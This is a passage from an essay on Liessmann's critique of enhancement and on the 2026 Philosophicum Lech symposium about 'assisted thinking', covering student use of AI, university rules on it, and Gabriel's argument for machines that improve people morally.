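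In *Alle Lust will Ewigkeit*, his 2021 book on the midnight song from *Zarathustra*, Liessmann starts from the story and warns against identifying Zarathustra with Nietzsche. He grants that *Zarathustra* contains Nietzsche's vision of the overman, but says it appears refracted and in literary disguise. The prophet preaches a great Yes to life while he is despondent and thinks of ending his own life. His companions, the "higher men", are neither forerunners of the overman nor better people. They include a magician who can no longer do magic, a soothsayer who cannot see the future and a pope who has lost his faith. They retain only some insight into their own failure.

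This reading makes it hard to use Zarathustra's speeches as a programme, which is a problem for transhumanists who quote them as slogans and for Ommeln, who quotes them as Nietzsche's own opinion. In the song's line "all pleasure wants eternity", eternity means the eternal recurrence of the same, in which a person lives the identical life again, including its ageing. Someone who could want that would not need a longer life or a better body, so the line does not support life extension, although it sounds like a motto for it.

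Not much depends on who wins. If transhumanists have misread Nietzsche, they lose an ancestor but none of their arguments.

### Suffering and consent

At Lech, Liessmann praised adventurers who deliberately seek out what they cannot control. Such praise is of little use to a man with dementia or his wife, who did not choose the disease, and a drug that stopped it would not deprive them of an adventure.

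Medicine has long been moving such limits. Heilinger mentions drugs for diseases that were once incurable, prostheses, and brain-computer interfaces. Anyone who believes that limits give life its shape has to explain why today's limits are the right ones. In 1850 a critic could have said that the frequent death of children taught parents humility, but few people now would want to return to those death rates for that reason.

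Heilinger doubts that an idea of the normal or natural human being can justify accepting all this as therapy while rejecting anything that goes beyond normal health. Human beings have always depended on technology and culture, so he questions whether new interventions attack their essence. He still advises watching for small changes that precede larger ones. He adds that some people are not ill but have had bad luck with their natural abilities. Enhancement could reduce that unfairness if they had access to it, but would increase it if only the wealthy did.

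Defenders of personal choice reply that competent adults may decide for themselves whether to use enhancement. Heilinger says that a decision against using these techniques also needs a justification. He also reports the argument that sharper minds would make people freer, because they could give better reasons for their decisions and pursue their interests more effectively. Liessmann's thoughts on running, waiting and adventure may persuade someone against enhancement, but they don't give her the right to stop her neighbour from using it.

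She does have a stake in her neighbour's choice if it changes what others expect of her. Heilinger's examples include a heart surgeon who considers taking a drug to stay alert. If the drug is safe, her patient benefits, and it would be odd to tell the patient that her tiredness is part of the human condition. But once most surgeons take it, the hospital may plan longer operating days, which makes it harder for a colleague who would rather sleep to refuse. Heilinger suggests that the conditions he sets for the pilot's pill may also apply to the surgeon. He thinks social reforms would achieve most of what makes enhancement attractive, with less moral risk, but he does not reject cautious use of such drugs in principle.

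## Letting AI think for us: the 2026 symposium

The 29th Philosophicum Lech, held from 22 to 27 September 2026, was about people who let machines or other people think for them. A student who has a chatbot write her seminar paper hands the work over, unlike a surgeon who takes a drug to stay alert but still performs the operation herself. Liessmann and Barbara Bleisch directed the symposium under the title *Betreutes Denken. Die neue Lust an der Unmündigkeit* ("Assisted thinking: the new desire for immaturity"). The first two words play on *betreutes Wohnen*, the German term for assisted living. The symposium sold out within four days.

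### Kant's guardians

Immaturity (*Unmündigkeit*) is Kant's term for the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. In ordinary German, the word refers to the status of a legal minor, who needs a guardian to sign for him. In his 1784 essay "What is enlightenment?", Kant called immaturity self-inflicted when people have enough understanding but lack the resolve and courage to use it. He blamed laziness and cowardice. He wrote that it is convenient to have a book that understands things for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me and a doctor who judges my diet for me, because then I need not think as long as I can pay. He also blamed the guardians, who warn people that walking alone is dangerous, although anyone who tried would learn to do it after a few falls.

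The organisers' announcement, Philosophicum Lech's *Die neue Lust an der Unmündigkeit*, updates Kant's list. A smartwatch now counts the calories, a "spiritual guide" looks after the soul, and AI answers emails, writes seminar papers, plans holidays and arranges the perfect date. Influencers and opinion-makers supply the "right" attitudes. The organisers ask why people give up their independence so gladly. They leave open whether it is only the laziness that Kant criticised or a social change that endangers the independent search for truth, personal freedom and democratic politics. The text is a joint announcement rather than a statement by Liessmann.

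It groups very different kinds of help together, while Kant's definition distinguishes between them more finely. A traveller who has an app translate a Japanese menu does not know Japanese, so nobody can accuse her of laziness or cowardice. If she then has it write her review of the meal, she is closer to what Kant meant. Harald Sonderegger, the president of the regional parliament, made a related point at the opening when he said that assisted thinking had always existed and that the more interesting question was how much of it we should want.

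AI was also only part of the programme. In *Philosophicum Lech fragt nach der neuen Unmündigkeit*, Marte (2026) lists ten lectures, on subjects including disinformation, conspiracy theories and psychiatric diagnoses, and describes only the last two lectures as being about the digital present. Anna-Verena Nosthoff spoke on "cybernetic authoritarianism", and the writer Rüdiger Safranski closed with remarks on the effects of AI. Schütt (2026) reports in *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten* ("How we humanise AI and devalue ourselves in the process") that Safranski thinks people approach AI too naively and submissively.

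### The directors disagree

For the first time, the two directors opened the symposium with a debate instead of a lecture. The fullest record is an agency report, News.at's *Der Wert von Denken und Dissens* (2026). Bleisch began by asking whether they had chosen the wrong title, since the large, enthusiastic turnout suggested a new desire for *maturity*. Liessmann replied that they were the wrong people to ask, because they were the ones doing the assisting. The German word for someone who assists, *Betreuer*, also means a thesis supervisor, and he had supervised hundreds of theses.

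Their first real disagreement was about language. Liessmann objected to gender-inclusive German on public radio and television, which he called tutelage with a clear educational mission. He said he would accept it at once if there had been a democratic decision. Bleisch thought this a tiny problem and was amazed that it upset him so much. The English-style apostrophe before a genitive *s*, which is spreading in Switzerland, annoys her, but she doesn't feel that anyone is supervising her.

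Bleisch's distinction is useful because not everything that irritates us is an attack on our independence. Liessmann's condition also fits Kant badly, since a vote might give broadcasters the right to choose certain word forms but wouldn't change how much guidance listeners receive. His complaint is about who authorised the guidance, which is a fair political question but a different one from whether people think for themselves.

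Bleisch then praised dissent, and Liessmann responded by criticising the Wiener Festwochen, a Vienna arts festival, for cancelling an appearance by the American technology investor Peter Thiel. He asked why people were afraid to listen to Thiel, since they could always say afterwards that they had never heard so much nonsense. Bleisch answered that there are positions a debate cannot and need not include, though she finds public discussion still very open and free. *Lech ringt um die Grenzen der Mündigkeit* (Marte, 2026) adds that Bleisch hoped liberal thinking would regain its strength. On this point Liessmann was closer than Bleisch to Kant, who thought that enlightenment requires above all the freedom to reason in public.

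### Written by AI, graded by AI

Liessmann warned that universities could end up in a loop in which AI grades papers that AI has written. Neither report records Bleisch objecting to what he said about AI.

This argument holds even if both systems work superbly. The paper then gets the top mark it deserves, but the student has learned nothing and the professor hasn't read a word. Bad papers would at least force someone to step in. The argument does assume that the paper is meant to benefit the student. If a company orders a market report, it hardly matters who wrote it as long as it is right, and anyone who regards a degree purely as a certificate for employers may feel the same about a thesis.

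Liessmann also said that pride in one's own thinking was under systematic attack and that critical objection was no longer encouraged. The remark fits Günther Anders's view that people cannot be proud of machines they did not make, though the reports do not have Liessmann mention Anders here. A student who has worked out an argument can be proud of it because she made it. If a chatbot produces it, she loses that reason for pride, but she need not feel Promethean shame, since she can use the machine without comparing herself to it.

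People can easily give up the pride they take in some skills, and few have missed the satisfaction of long division since they got calculators. Thinking about what to believe is harder to give up, because someone who stops doing it still has her beliefs but no longer knows why she holds them.

Liessmann's third claim was a prediction. News.at quotes him as saying that people who keep away from AI may be at a disadvantage now but will soon be very sought after, because they alone will "still be able to use AI sensibly". Marte's milder version refers to people who do not surrender to the technology uncritically. The quoted version makes sense if the scarce skill is judging an answer, since someone who has written ten essays unaided can see what is wrong with another, including one written by AI. But people seldom master a tool by avoiding it, and a complete abstainer would have no experience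 of how these systems go wrong, so Marte's version is easier to defend.

The argument is also surprising from Liessmann, because he values Bildung for its own sake and has spent twenty years criticising education that aims at what employers want.

Unlike the loop, the prediction depends on AI still needing competent people to check it. As long as AI makes mistakes that a trained reader can spot, Liessmann has a point. But if the systems become reliable enough, employers may stop paying for human checkers, and a student whose only reason for learning to think was to get hired would have taken a risk.

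### The theses and the Darmstadt decision

*Betreutes Denken* (Burtscher, 2026), a guest commentary in a regional newspaper, reports Liessmann as saying that students now write most degree theses with AI and that this is allowed.

"With AI" could mean anything from correcting commas to producing the whole text. A nationwide German survey of 4,910 students, Hochschule Darmstadt's *Mehr als 90% der Studierenden nutzen KI-basierte Tools wie ChatGPT fürs Studium* (2025), found that over 90 per cent used AI tools for their studies, up from 63 per cent in 2023. AI therefore probably plays some part in most theses, but the survey does not show that AI writes them. One of the most popular tools, for example, was the translation program DeepL. For *KI an Unis*, Weiss (2026) asked around at Austrian universities and found that their rules differ in the details. Students may generally use AI for support,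 but the work they hand in must be their own.

Burtscher also writes that Liessmann pointed to the university in Darmstadt, where professors and students had unanimously decided to do without AI. TU Darmstadt's guidance on generative AI suggests otherwise, since it began as a proposal for working with AI in teaching and supervision. Lecturers and students wrote it together and say that it is not final and that parts of it do not apply to every subject. The first version came out of a project on AI literacy, and the university's vice-president for teaching worked on it.

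A university that had given up AI entirely would hardly need such guidance. A single department may have decided to do without AI, or the decision may have come after the guidance, but Burtscher gives neither a department nor a date. Until someone finds the decision itself, the story is best treated as a second-hand report of something Liessmann said.

The philosophy institute in Greifswald is a similar documented case. It restricts generative AI in theses and published its reasons in July 2026 in Universität Greifswald's *Handreichung zur Verwendung von KI in Qualifikationsarbeiten* (2026). The section on the degree course promises study "with natural intelligence".

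### Does the help make students dependent?

If Liessmann is right about dependence, students who use AI should learn less than those who don't. The Hochschule Darmstadt survey cannot settle this because it measured how many students use AI, not what they learn. How much they learn probably depends on what they use it for, since a student still has to follow a chatbot's explanation of a proof but doesn't have to understand a paper it writes for her.

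That is a reason to share Liessmann's worry about papers that students do not write themselves, but not to renounce AI altogether, which would also take away a tutor that patiently explains a proof for the fourth time. Learning is not all that matters, however, because Kant was also concerned with courage, and a student could pass every test without ever contradicting anybody.

Gehring and Reinmann (2026), in *Vom Wert des eigenen Denkens*, take a position close to Liessmann's but draw a clearer practical consequence. They argue that anyone who wants to use AI with sovereignty must reliably learn to think without it. On this view, a first-year student might write her essays by hand, while a doctoral student might use whatever she likes. Abstaining would be a stage of training, as when a pilot learns to land before she relies on the autopilot. Petra Gehring is a philosopher at TU Darmstadt,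 but her article is not evidence for the decision there.

Burtscher thinks a journalist who uses AI to speed up research and test counterarguments remains in charge, and that the trouble starts when people adopt results without checking them. In the same column he puts Kant's question to a chatbot, which answers that assisted thinking usually begins when people give up small mental efforts because doing so is convenient, fast and often even reasonable. Checking is hard to keep up because giving up each small effort can be reasonable at the time, and a person may notice only much later that she has stopped checking.

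### From the stronger human to the dependent one

Transhumanists promise a human being who can do more. A student with a chatbot can also produce more than before, but without it she may be able to do less than a student of twenty years ago. The criticism has therefore shifted from people who want too much power over their own nature to people who give up an ability they already have.

Liessmann does not seem to have drawn this connection himself. None of the three accounts of his remarks at Lech reports him mentioning transhumanism, so the link is an interpretation. It also involves a tension, because in 2025 he criticised modern people for trying to eliminate everything they cannot control, while in 2026 he complained that they let others take control of their thinking. Both criticisms can apply to the same person, such as someone who plans her sleep to the minute by following her watch's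 instructions.

Liessmann's view of AI itself is harder to establish. In November 2023 he and Barbara Stöckl hosted a discussion on Austrian television about whether AI can make decisions as well as people, or even better. The programme notice, University of Lucerne's *ORF* (2023), lists these as questions for the guests, so it doesn't show what he thinks. In a June 2026 interview about cuts to Austria's science budget, *Philosoph Konrad Paul Liessmann* (Sichrovsky, 2026), he mentions AI only while defending opera, when he asks the interviewer whether he would cut culture for the sake of science because AI is the future and nobody needs opera. In the same interview he doubts whether all-round care by the state is desirable, and cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that the state is responsible for its citizens' security and not for their happiness. The symposium three months later has the same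 theme, but is concerned with care by apps rather than by the state.

These statements do not commit Liessmann to a view on whether machines think or could surpass people. His argument at Lech does not require one, because a student who hands over her thinking to a machine is no longer doing it herself, even if the machine really thinks.

### Gabriel's case for moral help from machines

The German philosopher Markus Gabriel expects the opposite effect. In a newspaper extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz*, Gabriel (2026) argues that we can and should develop AI systems that improve us morally. The extract appeared in January, eight months before the symposium, and does not mention Liessmann.

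Gabriel argues that people use language mainly to become clear about their feelings and to share them, and only secondarily to exchange information. A couple's quarrel about who takes out the rubbish, for example, is never just about the rubbish. Anyone who types such a quarrel into a chatbot therefore reveals far more than she realises, and the system can find patterns in it that she cannot see. Gabriel claims that today's models know us better than all psychotherapists, pastors and social scientists put together. He also argues that ethics begins with learning to express our feelings, because we cannot tell which impulses to follow and which to restrain until we have done so. A system that helps us express our feelings can therefore also help us make that judgement.

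This resembles Persson and Savulescu's proposal to improve people's moral dispositions, with software instead of drugs and genes. It also directly challenges the idea that guidance makes people immature. Someone who learns from a chatbot that he shouts when he feels ignored understands himself better, and he can use that understanding without the chatbot.

Gabriel's argument is weak where it moves from knowing people to improving them. In the extract, he cites no study showing that people who take a chatbot's advice treat others better. He himself observes that companies such as Google and Amazon can predict what we will want next and exploit every legal grey area, and that chatbots always encourage the user to carry on talking. A firm that knows when a man feels ignored can use that knowledge to help him apologise or to sell him something. Gabriel proposes building ethical aims into business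 models, with European funding for companies that treat ethics as an opportunity for innovation.

Even a well-meaning system could help the man in two ways. It might ask him what he was really angry about and leave him to talk to his partner, or it might write an apology for him to copy and send. His partner might be just as pleased with the copied apology, at least until they quarrelled about the rubbish again.
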